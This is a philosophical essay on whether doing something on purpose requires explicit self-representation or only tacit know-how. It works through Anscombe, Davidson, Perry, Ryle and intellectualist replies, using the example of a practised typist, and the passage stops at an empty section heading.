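# Tacit Know-How and Explicit Self-Representation as Conditions of Intentional Agency

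## The question and the terms it needs

Intentional agency is the capacity to do things on purpose. Philosophers, psychologists and social theorists disagree about how much an agent must know about what she is doing to have this capacity. Some hold that people who act on purpose must be aware of themselves as doing what they do, and the strictest version of this view requires them to actually think it or say it. Others appeal to skill, which a person shows in performance and often cannot describe. The disagreement covers much of daily life, because people seldom tell themselves that they are driving, cooking or talking while they do it.

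A practised typist is answering a letter from her landlord, who wants to know when the roofers may come. She is thinking about whether Monday is too soon and whether she will be at home, while her fingers type "The work can begin on Monday." As part of typing that sentence she types the word "begin", and as part of typing that word she presses the g with her left index finger. Which of these things does she do intentionally? She is plainly answering the letter intentionally. Surely she also types the sentence intentionally, since she decided what to say. Typing the word is probably intentional, though she may not remember preferring "begin" to "start". It is hard to say whether pressing the g is intentional. She did not think about it, and she might need a moment to work out which finger she used. Yet it was not a twitch, because if she had been typing "start", the same finger would have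 pressed the t.

Two more things she does are hard to classify. If her fingers hit the keys in the wrong order and "being" appears on the screen, she typed that word, but not on purpose. She also drums on the desk without noticing while she thinks of her next sentence. Harry Frankfurt and David Velleman classify such drumming as mere activity, a category between actions and things that simply happen to a person. Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, counts it as action because skilled driving and violin playing often involve just as little attention.

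### Action, intention, agency

An action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to her. Her arm may go up because she raises it to bid at an auction or because a muscle spasms, and only the first is an action. An intentional action is one she does on purpose under at least one description of it.

The clause about descriptions comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who gave the modern philosophy of action much of its shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* illustrates it with someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. If that is one event, it is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". The typist's slip works in the same way: she intentionally typed a word of her reply, and unintentionally typed "being". On this view the slip is still her action,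 because some description makes it intentional. (Alvin Goldman preferred to count two actions in such cases, one of which generates the other.)

An action's parts are different from its descriptions, though the two are easily confused. Pressing the g key, making a click and wearing out a spring are one event under three descriptions. Pressing the g key is also part of answering the letter, which is a separate and much longer event. Redescribing the longer event therefore doesn't give a description of the keystroke. Someone who calls answering the letter intentional still has to say whether its parts are intentional too, and down to how small a part.

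"On purpose" is also unclear in some cases. Anscombe imagined a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. The typist who knows that her clatter annoys the neighbour is in a similar but less serious position. The example of the g does not depend on such cases, so this report can set them aside.

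Intention is the state, or the aspect of an action, by which an agent is directed at doing something. Philosophers disagree about which it is. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, introduced the subject under three heads: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. For the typist, the contrast between future and present matters most. At breakfast she intended to answer the landlord after lunch but had not yet done anything about it. Davidson came to think that such pure intending was a state in its own right that could not be reduced to action, since a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. People can also act intentionally without planning to, as when they wave an arm, so John Searle distinguished a prior intention to do something from an "intention in action", which is directed at what the agent is doing now. If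 the typist intends her keystrokes at all, she intends them in this second way, since she does not plan each one beforehand.

Many philosophers now treat both forms as mental states. Anscombe, who tied intentional action to a certain sense of the question "Why?", resisted distinguishing them sharply. If someone asks the typist why she is opening a drawer, she may answer "I'm writing to the landlord" or "I'm going to write to the landlord", and Anscombe sees little difference between the two replies. The definition above doesn't settle the dispute, because it allows an intention to precede the act or to exist only in it.

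Agency is the capacity to act. On a common conception, it is the capacity to act *intentionally*, and unintentional actions such as slips depend on intentional ones. But some philosophers hold that an agent can start something for no reason and with no prior intent, and others point to simple organisms that seem to act although they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. It seems safer to start with a definition of agency that does not require intention.

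### Representation and tacit competence

A representation is a state or sign that stands for something and presents it as being a certain way, accurately or not. A map is a representation, and so is the belief that the landlord lives in Leeds. The usual theory of action relies heavily on representations, because it explains what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and it takes these to have contents that could be stated in a sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether all agents need representations. Kim Sterelny, for example, has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire would.

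Philosophers also use "intentionality" for directedness in general, which often causes confusion. A belief about Leeds has intentionality in that sense because it is about Leeds, even if nobody formed it on purpose. In this report, "intentional" means "on purpose" unless it is part of an author's technical term.

Tacit know-how is competence that an agent shows in performance but does not, or cannot, put into words. It overlaps with what Gilbert Ryle called "knowing how". Our typist does not mention that she starts each sentence with a capital, though she could, but she may be unable to recite the bottom row of the keyboard without moving her fingers. Know-how can be tacit even when the agent is aware of what she is doing. A violinist, for example, can attend closely to every bar she plays and have no words for how she does it.

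### Four degrees of self-relation

An agent can relate to what she is doing in more than one way, and dividing actions into conscious and unconscious leaves out most of the detail. The four degrees below are a working scheme that no single author proposed.

At the lowest degree there is no self-relation, as when a fly passes close to the typist's eye and she blinks. Behaviour at this level may sometimes be more complex, as in a case Ally recounts. In May 1987 a Canadian named Kenneth Parks drove 14 miles to the house of his wife's parents, killed his mother-in-law and nearly killed his father-in-law. A year later a court cleared him because he had been sleepwalking. Ally places the case on the border between action and mere happening, because Parks controlled a car and his own limbs but seems not to have governed what he did. His behaviour may therefore belong slightly higher on the scale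 than the blink.

The next term is implicit self-relation, in which the agent has the action as her own without any separate thought about herself. The typist, absorbed in the question of Monday, does not wonder whose fingers are moving. *Understanding conative phenomenology* (Kriegel, 2013) describes something like this for decisions, a dim awareness of oneself as the one deciding that stays at the fringe of attention. Kriegel distinguishes this awareness from the explicit judgment that it was I who decided, and he thinks the awareness puts a person in a position to make that judgment. He concedes that its existence is controversial outside phenomenology, the tradition that studies experience from the first-person point of view.

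Another degree is explanation on request, the ability to say what one is doing when asked. When a colleague asks the typist what she is doing, she answers at once, "Writing to the landlord about the roof," though no such sentence was in her mind. She had this ability before he asked. It also varies with how the action is described. She can easily account for the letter and the sentence, and for "begin" if pressed. She can say that the g belongs in "begin", but quite possibly not which finger she used to type it. A person can therefore be at different degrees with respect to different things she is doing at the same time.

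Explicit self-representation is an occurrent thought or statement, one that actually takes place at the time, in which the agent represents herself as doing something. For example, a typist on the telephone says "Hang on, I'm just answering the landlord," or a beginner mutters "Now I'm pressing the g." It is not obvious that the higher degrees of self-representation include the lower ones. Something that can produce the sentence "I am typing" might lack the implicit sense of typing as its own act.

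### The two conditions

A condition is necessary for something if the thing does not occur without it, and sufficient if meeting the condition guarantees that the thing occurs. A working keyboard is necessary for typing a letter but not sufficient.

- Self-representation is necessary: an agent does a thing intentionally only if, while doing it, she explicitly represents herself as doing it.
- Tacit know-how is necessary: an agent does a thing intentionally only if she exercises tacit know-how in doing it.
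- Tacit know-how is sufficient: if an agent does a thing by exercising tacit know-how for it, she does it intentionally.

This is the strictest form of the claim about self-representation. It requires that the agent "explicitly represents herself as doing it". A much weaker form requires only that she "could explain, if asked, that she is doing it", and an even weaker one requires only an implicit self-relation.

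Know-how and self-representation are logically independent. An agent can have either without the other, and all four combinations could turn up in one office.

| | Represents herself as typing | Does not represent herself as typing |
|---|---|---|
| Has tacit know-how for typing | The practised typist says "I'm typing the reply now" and keeps her rhythm | The same typist is absorbed in the question of Monday |
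| Lacks tacit know-how for typing | A learner on her first day finds each key on a chart and says which one she is pressing | A visitor's sleeve drags across the keys |

Because either feature can occur without the other, a theorist can require both for intentional action, only one, or neither. If explicit self-representation is necessary, the absorbed typist is not typing intentionally. Requiring tacit know-how instead rules out the learner, which sounds odd because beginners seem to type very deliberately. Anyone who says that know-how is sufficient for intentional action and self-representation is necessary for it must also say that nobody ever exercises know-how without representing herself as acting, and the absorbed typist looks like a clear counterexample.

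Each demand can apply to the single act or to the agent's general capacities. O'Brien remarks in *Intentional agency* that philosophers have put more energy into intentional actions than into the question of what an intentional agent is, and that neglect does some harm here. If every intentional keystroke must come with a thought about oneself, the demand is on acts, and the typist fails it hundreds of times a minute. She does meet the demand on agents that only a being able to think about itself can press a key intentionally, even when her mind is on the roof. Davidson's view that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires is also a demand on agents, since it excludes animals but doesn't require speakers to describe what they are doing as they do it.

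Know-how divides in the same way. The learner has no skill at typing, but she has been pressing, pointing and reaching since infancy, and a theorist might require only those skills. The ability to explain an action on request falls in between, because it is a capacity, but one the typist must have for this particular letter at the time she types it.

Paul Ricoeur and Anthony Giddens took positions between the two conditions. Ricoeur, a French philosopher, held in *Freedom and Nature* (1950) that willing and acting have a "practical intentionality", meaning that they are directed at something to be done rather than an object to be known. McGuirk's *Phenomenological Considerations of Habit* quotes him as saying that habit abolishes only "reflexive knowing and willing", so a person acting from habit still makes knowing use of movements she does not think about. Giddens, a British sociologist,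 argued in *The Constitution of Society* (1984) that most of what people know about how to go on in social life belongs to "practical consciousness", which they cannot directly express in words. He still expected competent actors to be able to explain most of what they do if asked.

Artificial agents raise the same question because know-how and self-representation can be more widely separated in them than they usually are in people. A robot arm might learn to type by trial and error without representing itself as typing. A language model, a program trained on text to produce more text, can print "I am sending your letter now" when it has no means of sending anything. Most human adults have had long practice both at doing things and at talking about what they do, so people judging intention in everyday life rarely have to choose between the two. Philosophers also disagree about how to decide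 whether any non-human agent has intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Daniel Dennett thinks it appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour successfully, while realists require the right internal states with the right contents. By Dennett's standard, the robot arm may count as trying to type a letter if that description helps predict what it does, but a realist would want to examine its internal states.

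## The case for requiring self-knowledge

People who do something on purpose can usually say what they are doing, and it would be odd if they had to find out first. The typist does not read her own screen to learn that she is writing to the landlord. Anscombe built her account on this ordinary fact, and many later philosophers who require self-knowledge for intentional action have started from her argument. In compressed form it runs:

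1. An action is intentional, under a given description, if and only if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it under that description.
2. The question does not apply if the agent can truly reply "I was not aware I was doing that."
3. It does not apply either if she is aware of doing it only because she noticed, as a bystander might.
4. So an agent who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it, and knows this without observation.

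### Anscombe's question "Why?"

"Why?" has many senses. Someone who asks why the kettle is whistling only wants a cause, and a person who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains something she did without giving a reason for doing it. Anscombe could not define her sense of the question as the one that asks for the agent's reason for acting, because "reason for acting" needs explaining as much as "intentional" does, and the definition would have been circular. She therefore approached the right sense indirectly, by collecting the replies with which a person can reject the question.

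One way to reject the question "Why are you doing that?" is to answer "I was not aware I was doing that." This answer can apply to an action under one description but not another. Someone who unknowingly alerts a burglar by turning on a light can reject the question of why she alerted the burglar, but not the question of why she turned on the light. A typist who hadn't noticed she was drumming on the desk can likewise reject the question "Why are you drumming on the desk?", so by this test her drumming is not intentional.

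Anscombe also held that the question "Why?" does not apply when a person knows what she is doing only by observation. A woman crossing a road may see the lights change and realise that her steps set them off, but she knows that she is working the lights only because she noticed it. Knowledge without observation is not limited to intentional action, since people also know without looking whether a knee is bent. Someone falling asleep may feel her leg jerk and know without looking that it jerked, but she does not know without observation what made it jerk. If a bang makes her jump, she does know the cause without observation. Anscombe called this a "mental cause" and distinguished it from a reason, though she admitted that the line is not always sharp, as when somebody puts a thing down "because he told me to".

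Acceptable answers to her question include a further purpose, a past harm ("he killed my brother"), a motive such as friendship, and "for no particular reason." A doodler who gives the last answer has accepted the question and answered it, just as a man who says "None" has answered the question of how much money he has on him. But Anscombe thought that if this were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

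Anscombe called an agent's knowledge of what she is doing practical knowledge. In one of her examples, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both the list and the detective's record, but the man picked up margarine, the detective's mistake is in the record and the man's is in what he did. The man can't put his mistake right by correcting the list. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is practical in that, like the shopping list, it sets a standard for what happens. Anscombe also considered a man who directs a building project without seeing it and knows what the builders are doing because he gave the orders. She recognized that it is unclear how this can be knowledge if the builders don't carry out the orders.

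Someone who is unaware of what she is doing has no answer to "Why?", but it doesn't obviously follow that she isn't doing it on purpose. Suppose a man arrives late for every lunch with his brother and for nothing else. His friends may suspect that he keeps his brother waiting on purpose without knowing it. Anscombe's definition of intentional action excludes this, so anyone who finds the suspicion believable has some reason to doubt the definition. The argument from unawareness to unintentional action is valid, but her definition already contains much of its conclusion.

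### What the agent must be able to say

None of this requires the agent to think about herself while she acts. Anscombe argued that calling an action intentional does not attribute to it any extra feature that it has at the time, and she argued against tracing the "real" intention back to an inner act that sets the movements going. She thought that a person's practical reasoning, written out in full, is absurd as a report of what went through the person's mind but useful for showing an order among descriptions of the action. The typist is pressing keys in order to type a sentence, typing it in order to answer the landlord, and answering him in order to get the roof mended. She can explain this order if asked, but it was there before anyone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that the knowledge Anscombe required need not involve any conscious belief.

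Anscombe's argument therefore supports requiring that an agent be able to explain her action on request, without having to observe herself. Ruling out observation matters for the smaller parts of an action. If a typist has to watch her hand to find out which finger types the g, she knows the answer only as an onlooker could. By this test, she typed "begin" intentionally but did not intentionally use her left index finger. It is unclear whether she typed the g intentionally, since she may know that she typed it only because she can spell the word.

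An agent's explanation can also be wrong. Anscombe's man at the pump says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. Anscombe asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so, and she takes more than the agent's word into account.

### Beliefs inside the intention

Velleman and Kieran Setiya make self-knowledge part of intention. On their accounts, intending to do something involves believing that one is doing it or will do it. Ordinary speech gives this some support. People express an intention by saying "I am going to write to him", which sounds like a statement of belief, and Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to write to him, but I might not" sounds peculiar. The belief would be present in both future intention and intentional action, so it could also explain what they have in common.

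In his early version, Velleman defined intentions as self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfilment and that represent themselves as such. He added that people have a general desire to know what they are doing. When the typist comes to expect that she will write "Monday", that desire gives her a motive to write it, because she then does what she expected and understands what she is doing. Michael Bratman objected that the same desire would motivate people to fulfil too many of their beliefs. Someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word, for example, should be pushed towards doing so. Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim or disposition that operates below the level of the person, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bratman's problem remains. Ally objects that such an intellectual picture of agency leaves no room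 for genuine self-determination.

For Setiya, the belief can guide and motivate what the agent does, and it includes her reason. The blog essay *Setiya on intentional action* (2009) describes it as a "higher-order desire-like belief" that she is doing the thing for a reason. This is much more than Anscombe required. The typist must represent herself as writing to the landlord because the roof leaks, but she need not be thinking so at the time, since people are not thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. Setiya's condition therefore falls between two degrees of self-relation in the scheme above, the ability to explain oneself and the occurrent thought.

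Grice thought that any such view permits wishful thinking. Before the typist decides to write, she may have no good evidence that she will, yet on these accounts deciding to write partly consists in coming to believe that she will. Velleman replied that the evidence arrives together with the belief. Once she intends to write, and knows that her intentions of this kind are effective, she has good grounds for believing that she will. Critics answer with the case of a man at the edge of a chasm who has no evidence that he can leap it. Even if believing that he will clear it would ensure that he does, it does not seem rational for him to adopt the belief for that reason. Setiya suggests that people who know how to do a thing are exempt from the usual demand for prior evidence.

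Clark argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, but that this belief is no part of the intention. If Clark is right, self-knowledge could accompany every intentional action without being what makes it intentional.

Searle's proposal in *Intentionality* (1983) looks at first like the strongest, since he held that every intention refers to itself. He argued from cases in which an intention causes the right movement in the wrong way. Suppose a man plans to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the plan makes him so nervous that he shakes. He shook because of his plan, but he did not carry it out. Searle concluded that an intention must represent how it is to be fulfilled. The content of the man's plan is roughly that he will shake by carrying out this very intention. If he acted on the plan, he would also have an intention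 in action, whose content is that his body shakes as a result of this intention in action. His nerves made him shake without one, so the plan went unfulfilled.

The "this" in these formulas refers to the intention, not to the person who has it. Searle did not suppose that people think the formula to themselves. He gave a parallel account of seeing, on which a visual experience of a yellow car is accurate only if the car is causing that very experience. Nobody believes that drivers think about their visual experiences whenever they look at the road. Even if his view solves the problem of the nervous signaller, it does not make explicit self-representation a condition of acting.

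### The carbon copier

Davidson thought a person can do something intentionally without knowing or believing that he is doing it. He described someone who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. The writer has no confidence that the impression is reaching the bottom of the stack, but Davidson held that if it is, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. Setiya has a related case about a patient whose hand is recovering from paralysis. She tries to clench it behind her back while it is anaesthetised, and cannot tell whether she has succeeded. If she has, it seems that she clenched her fist intentionally without believing that she did.

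Gilbert Harman and Velleman replied that people in such cases intend only to try. The copier knows that he is trying, so the belief condition holds for what he intends. But if only six copies come out legible, this reply implies that he still did everything he intended, because he did try. He would surely disagree. The reply also means giving up Anscombe's view that practical knowledge is knowledge of what actually happens. Ozaltun defends her view and cites John McDowell, who holds that an agent has such knowledge only if what the agent says is happening really is happening.

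Setiya responded by weakening the condition. Sinhababu (2013) quotes the weaker version in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*: someone who does a thing intentionally believes that she is doing it, or is more confident of it than she would otherwise be, or is doing it by doing other things for which that condition holds. The copier easily satisfies this. He is more confident of getting ten copies than he would be if he wrote lightly, and he makes them by pressing hard, which he believes he is doing. The weakened condition may well be true, but a small rise in confidence can satisfy it, and that is much less than the typist shows when she readily answers her colleague.

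Michael Thompson and Will Small defended the knowledge condition in full. They relied on the fact that verbs can describe a person as doing something she never finishes. A woman may be driving to a friend's house, and know that she is, even if an accident stops her halfway or she has just taken a wrong turning. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, explains how they applied this to Davidson's copier by dividing the example into two cases. In the normal case, a man who wants ten copies writes on the top sheet, checks the bottom one, and does the remaining sheets again if the impression was too faint. He is making ten copies throughout, and he knows it, whether or not his first attempt marked the tenth sheet. In the other case, the copier has only one chance. Thompson and Small concede that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them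 intentionally. In their view, his success is luck, like winning a lottery.

The treatment of the ordinary copier is convincing and removes much of the force of Davidson's example, but the treatment of the desperate copier is unconvincing. Kirley objects that it confuses a success that surprises the agent with a success that is a fluke. Suppose a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die and wins unless that number comes up. She will hardly be surprised to win, but she does not win intentionally. A dancer who has managed a difficult move in practice may walk on stage convinced that she will get it wrong. If she gets it right, she will be surprised, but she will still have done it intentionally. Kirley likens the desperate copier, who has a single chance, to the dancer because he can make ten copies at once and could do it again in similar conditions.

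Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, look for cases in which luck is less of a distraction. In 2003 Albert Pujols batted .359, against a major-league average of .263, and got 212 hits in 157 games. It seems absurd to deny that he got many of those hits intentionally, since years of practice went into them. But a batter who fails nearly two times in three could very easily have been wrong in believing, mid-swing, that he was getting a hit, and knowledge usually requires that one could not so easily have been wrong. Shepherd and Carter conclude that intentional action tolerates a higher risk of failure than knowledge does. They give a similar example of a cook who hates mess and cracks an egg without spilling any down the side of the bowl, something the cook often fails to do. John Schwenkler, writing on Anscombe, concedes that her claim has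 exceptions but thinks they are decidedly unusual, which is difficult to accept if an act as ordinary as cracking an egg can be one.

Juan Piñeros Glasscock raises a more technical objection that does not depend on the task being difficult. Suppose the typist is typing a legible letter while her ribbon slowly runs dry, and she keeps believing that the letter is legible. At some moment her belief is true, and a millisecond later it is false. She can't tell the two moments apart, so at the earlier one she is right partly by accident and does not know that the letter is legible. Yet she is presumably still typing legibly on purpose then. The debate is unsettled, but Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese have answered that defenders can keep a suitable knowledge condition if they give up Anscombe's idea that some kinds of action are intentional whenever they occur.

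A more modest condition fits all these cases. In the essay that contains the copier, Davidson suggested that an agent must know what she does under some description, even if she does not know it under every description that makes it intentional. The copier knows that he is writing and pressing hard, Pujols knows that he is swinging at the ball, and the cook knows that she is cracking an egg. The patient with the numb hand is the most awkward case, since she may know only that she is trying to clench it. This condition is weaker than Anscombe's, but it still excludes the typist's unnoticed drumming, unless the typist knows it under some other description.

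### Whether action needs an "I"

The copier would express his knowledge by saying "I am pressing hard." This leaves open whether the knowledge itself must include a thought about himself. Ricoeur later complained that Anscombe and Davidson had focused so closely on the "what" and the "why" of action that they lost sight of the "who". The philosophers who did argue about the "who" started mostly from John Perry's story about a shopper who unknowingly leaves a trail of sugar from his own cart.

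In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him about the mess. He pushed his trolley up one side of a tall counter and down the other, and the trail grew thicker with every lap. Then he realised that the torn bag was in his own trolley, and he stopped to deal with it.

Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess. This belief was true and was about him, but it did not make him look in his own trolley. Learning that John Perry was making a mess would not have helped either, unless he also believed that he was John Perry. The same problem arises with any other name or description. He stopped only when he came to believe what he would have expressed by saying "I am making a mess." Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and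 "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. Perry called the "I" in this sentence an essential indexical because replacing it with any other term would leave his behavior unexplained.

The example supports the claim that some actions depend on an "I"-thought, but not that all do. Perry was pushing his trolley intentionally even before he had that thought. He needed it because he had learned about himself from a trail on the floor, as he might have learned about a stranger, and had to connect that information to his own actions.

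Perry went on to argue, in *Thought without Representation* (1986), that people can often think and act without representing themselves. He imagined the inhabitants of Z-land, who never travel or talk about the weather anywhere else. They say "It's raining" and fetch their umbrellas without needing a name for Z-land or any idea of it. Their remarks still concern Z-land, because that is where they live and where the rain affects them. Similarly, someone reaching for a cup of coffee has to be sensitive to how far it is from her, although she does not appear in what she sees. She sees distances from her own body and reaches with her own arm, so the information can only concern her. The typist's hands find the g in a similar way. She would have to think of herself as herself if, say, she found an unsigned letter in the printer and wondered who had written it.

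In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that there is anything special about "I", even in Perry's supermarket case. Lois Lane wants to meet Superman but ignores Clark Kent because she does not know that they are the same man. How people act towards something depends on how they think of it, and Cappelen and Dever think Perry's shopper is another example of this. They add that an agent could manage with only third-person beliefs and goals. It would have a set of actions it could perform, and would perform one when doing so would bring about something it wanted, such as the door being shut.

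Opponents of Cappelen and Dever can use an earlier example of Perry's. If you and Perry both believe that a bear is about to attack him, and both want him to survive, he will curl up in a ball and you will run for help. You share the third-person belief and the wish, so it seems he must also have a belief that he would express with "me". Cappelen and Dever can reply that the two of you have different actions available, since you cannot curl up his body. Something must still connect his belief about Perry with the body that is going to curl up. But that connection might be a fact about how he is built, as in Perry's later account of the coffee cup, rather than a thought.

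In *The First Person* (1975), Anscombe argued that "I" does not refer to anything. The essay *What am I and What am I doing?* contends that this doctrine and her account of practical knowledge belong together, and that philosophers who reject the doctrine while keeping the account have misunderstood both. Anscombe imagined people who each have the letter "A" stamped on the inside of the wrist and use it to report their own actions, which they learn about by observation. When one of them says "A is typing", the sentence is true and about the speaker, but Anscombe denied that using "A" this way would give them self-consciousness. If that is right, practical knowledge requires more than the ability to make true statements about one's own actions using a word that picks out oneself.

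### Infants and animals

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what the natural expression of an intention is, and pointed to a cat stalking a bird. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter, 2020) explains why Anscombe objected. She agreed that the cat has an intention but denied that its movements express it, any more than a stalling engine expresses the car's being about to stop. In her view, expressing an intention requires language or some other convention. She also gave the example of a bird that lands on a twig to get some seed, but the twig is smeared with lime, a sticky paste for trapping birds. The bird lands on the twig intentionally but in the lime unintentionally. Its unawareness of the lime matters even though it cannot say "I was not aware I was doing that."

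If the bird can't confirm any description of its action, we still need to explain what makes one right and another wrong. Richard Moran and Martin Stone answer that people supply the descriptions, choosing those that make sense of what the animal is after. Martin Gustafsson objects that this turns animal intention into "anthropomorphic fiction", and appeals instead to what is good for a creature of that kind. Richter points out that a dog may plainly be trying to eat chocolate, which is bad for dogs, and that anyone can see this without knowing any biology. He seems right about the dog. Observation may not settle finer questions, such as whether a dog with a ball wants to keep it or have somebody throw it again, but those questions may have no precise answer.

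Infants are a harder case for anyone who wants to limit intention to speakers, because they later become speakers. By about eight months, many babies will pull a cloth towards them to get a toy on it, and they are less likely to pull the cloth when the toy is not on it. They cannot yet say "I", and most will not recognise themselves in a mirror for most of another year, yet it is natural to say that they pull the cloth on purpose.

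Setiya's condition excludes the baby and the cat, unless they believe that they are acting for a reason. Defenders of such conditions usually accept this, and distinguish acting for a reason, which involves self-knowledge, from the merely purposive behaviour of other animals. Some add that learning to speak changes the kind of intention a creature has, since an adult can make up her mind about something long before her behaviour shows it. The distinction may be a good one, but it limits the condition to one sort of intentional agent. It also means that a child who keeps pulling the cloth in the same way starts at some point to do it intentionally in the full sense, though nobody could tell when by watching her.

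Anscombe's argument seems to require language because it uses the question "Why?", which only a speaker can answer or reject. The requirement that an agent know what she is doing does not itself require language, since a bird landing on a limed twig can be aware of the twig but not the lime. Anscombe kept the question while allowing that animals have intentions. She held that "intentional" refers to a form of description, which she thought people could apply to creatures that cannot describe themselves. On this view, the question serves to explain what kind of description this is, and an agent can have intentions without being able to answer it.

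No argument here supports the strictest condition, that an agent must explicitly represent herself as acting while she acts. The requirement that she be able to explain her action on request has better support, at least for people who can talk. If a colleague asked the typist why she was writing to the landlord, and she sincerely replied that she had no idea she was, he would have strong evidence that she wasn't doing it on purpose. The cat's failure to reply is no evidence either way, because it couldn't have replied even if it was acting on purpose.

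## Knowing how and its link to intentional action

Some philosophers think that intentional action depends on practical competence, and not on anything an agent could say about herself. A cat, for example, is good at stalking birds but cannot answer the question "Why?" Most discussions of the idea start from Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case.

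### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent may learn them all by heart and still play badly, because he also has to notice which maxim suits the position and see how to apply it. Further maxims about applying maxims would not help, since he could misapply those too. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule is being able to act in accordance with it, rather than knowing an additional fact.

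He was attacking the doctrine that a deed is intelligent only because the agent also performs an inner act of considering a rule. On his own view, acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, much as dancing gracefully requires no extra movements. His main argument was that the doctrine leads to an infinite regress. Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct it, but one version runs:

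1. Anyone who does something intelligently uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth, such as a rule for doing it.
3. To use her knowledge of a truth, a person must first consider that truth.
4. Considering a truth is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly, and it helps only if they do it intelligently.
5. So anyone who acts intelligently must first consider a rule, and before that a rule for considering the rule, and so on without end.

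Nobody could finish such a series, or even start it. Since people do act intelligently, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected premise 2. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of following an instruction manual, which already takes skill because the reader must know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If she needed a second manual for that, she would need a third for the second, so people must be able to use some skills without instructions.

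### The intellectualist reply

*Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson 2001) defends premise 2. It argues for intellectualism, the view that a person knows how to do something if she knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for her to do it. Grammar gives the view some support. "She knows how to swim" resembles "She knows where to find a newspaper", and a person knows where to find a newspaper if she knows a truth that answers the question of where to find one. But Italians can also say *sa nuotare*, "she knows to swim", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowledge, so resting the theory on English would be risky.

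Stanley and Williamson escape the regress by rejecting premise 3 in the sense that Ryle needs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, their reply depends on what "considering" means. If it means deliberately bringing a truth to mind, premise 3 is false. Carl Ginet pointed out that people leaving a room use their knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without formulating that thought. If considering can also be automatic, as when a driver registers that the light is red and brakes, premise 3 may be true. But premise 1 is plausible only for things people do on purpose, since a clown who tumbles deliberately uses his knowledge of how to tumble and a man who trips over a rug does not. Automatic considering is not done on purpose, so it requires no further know-how and the regress stops.

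In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) objected that the considering might be intentional but unconscious, though there seems little reason to think it always is. Brian Weatherson has a better objection. A driver reversing her car may remember to check her blind spot at the right moment without having decided to remember. Her remembering is intelligent but not intentional, and it seems to draw on her know-how. If using a known truth can be intelligent in the same way, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can answer that her remembering is only evidence of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age but are not guided by it. This answer does not fit the driver's case very well, because what she has learned about reversing surely guides when she looks.

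Loosening the idea of considering a truth also creates a problem. *How do we know how?* (2007) presents it as a dilemma, since on a strict reading the theory leaves out central cases of knowing how, and on a loose one it is no longer clear what counts as knowing a truth.

Ryle's chess player creates a separate difficulty, because a person can know the relevant truth about how to do something and still be unable to do it. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." If the beginner believes her, he knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he would still sink. Stanley and Williamson therefore require that a person know this truth under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of the way of swimming as someone does who can act on the thought. Critics object that this is know-how under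 another name, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does not solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a system can execute. Anyone who represents swimming in that way is able to swim. If that is what intellectualists mean, they are closer to Ryle than they first appear, because they too make ability part of knowing how.

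### Knowing a truth without thinking it

Under the intellectualist formula, a typist knows how to type only if she knows, of some way of typing, that *she* could type that way. Knowing how people in general type is not enough. She need not think about this knowledge of herself while she types, just as she need not think about the belief that Setiya requires. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) denies that knowledge of a fact is by nature contemplative and holds that such knowledge is directly involved in action.

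Some intellectualists go further and allow that a skilled person might deny what she knows. When players catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead of it at least once during its flight, but they believe they watch it all the way. They know how to catch, and the jumps are part of how they do it. On Robert Stalnaker's account, to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The players regularly rely on the jumps, so by this standard they believe that looking ahead of the ball is a way to catch it, even if they deny it. They can hold this true belief alongside their false belief about their eyes. Whether or not this stretches the word "belief" too far, an intellectualist who accepts it does not require explicit self-representation for know-how, or even the ability to explain one's method on request.

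The strictest condition requires an agent to think "I am doing this" whenever she acts on purpose. The absorbed typist is a better objection to this condition than Ryle's regress. The regress works only if the agent must think the thought on purpose, because each thought would then be an intentional act that required another thought. A defender of the condition can reply, as Stanley and Williamson did to Ryle, that the thought simply comes to her.

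### Three senses of "tacit"

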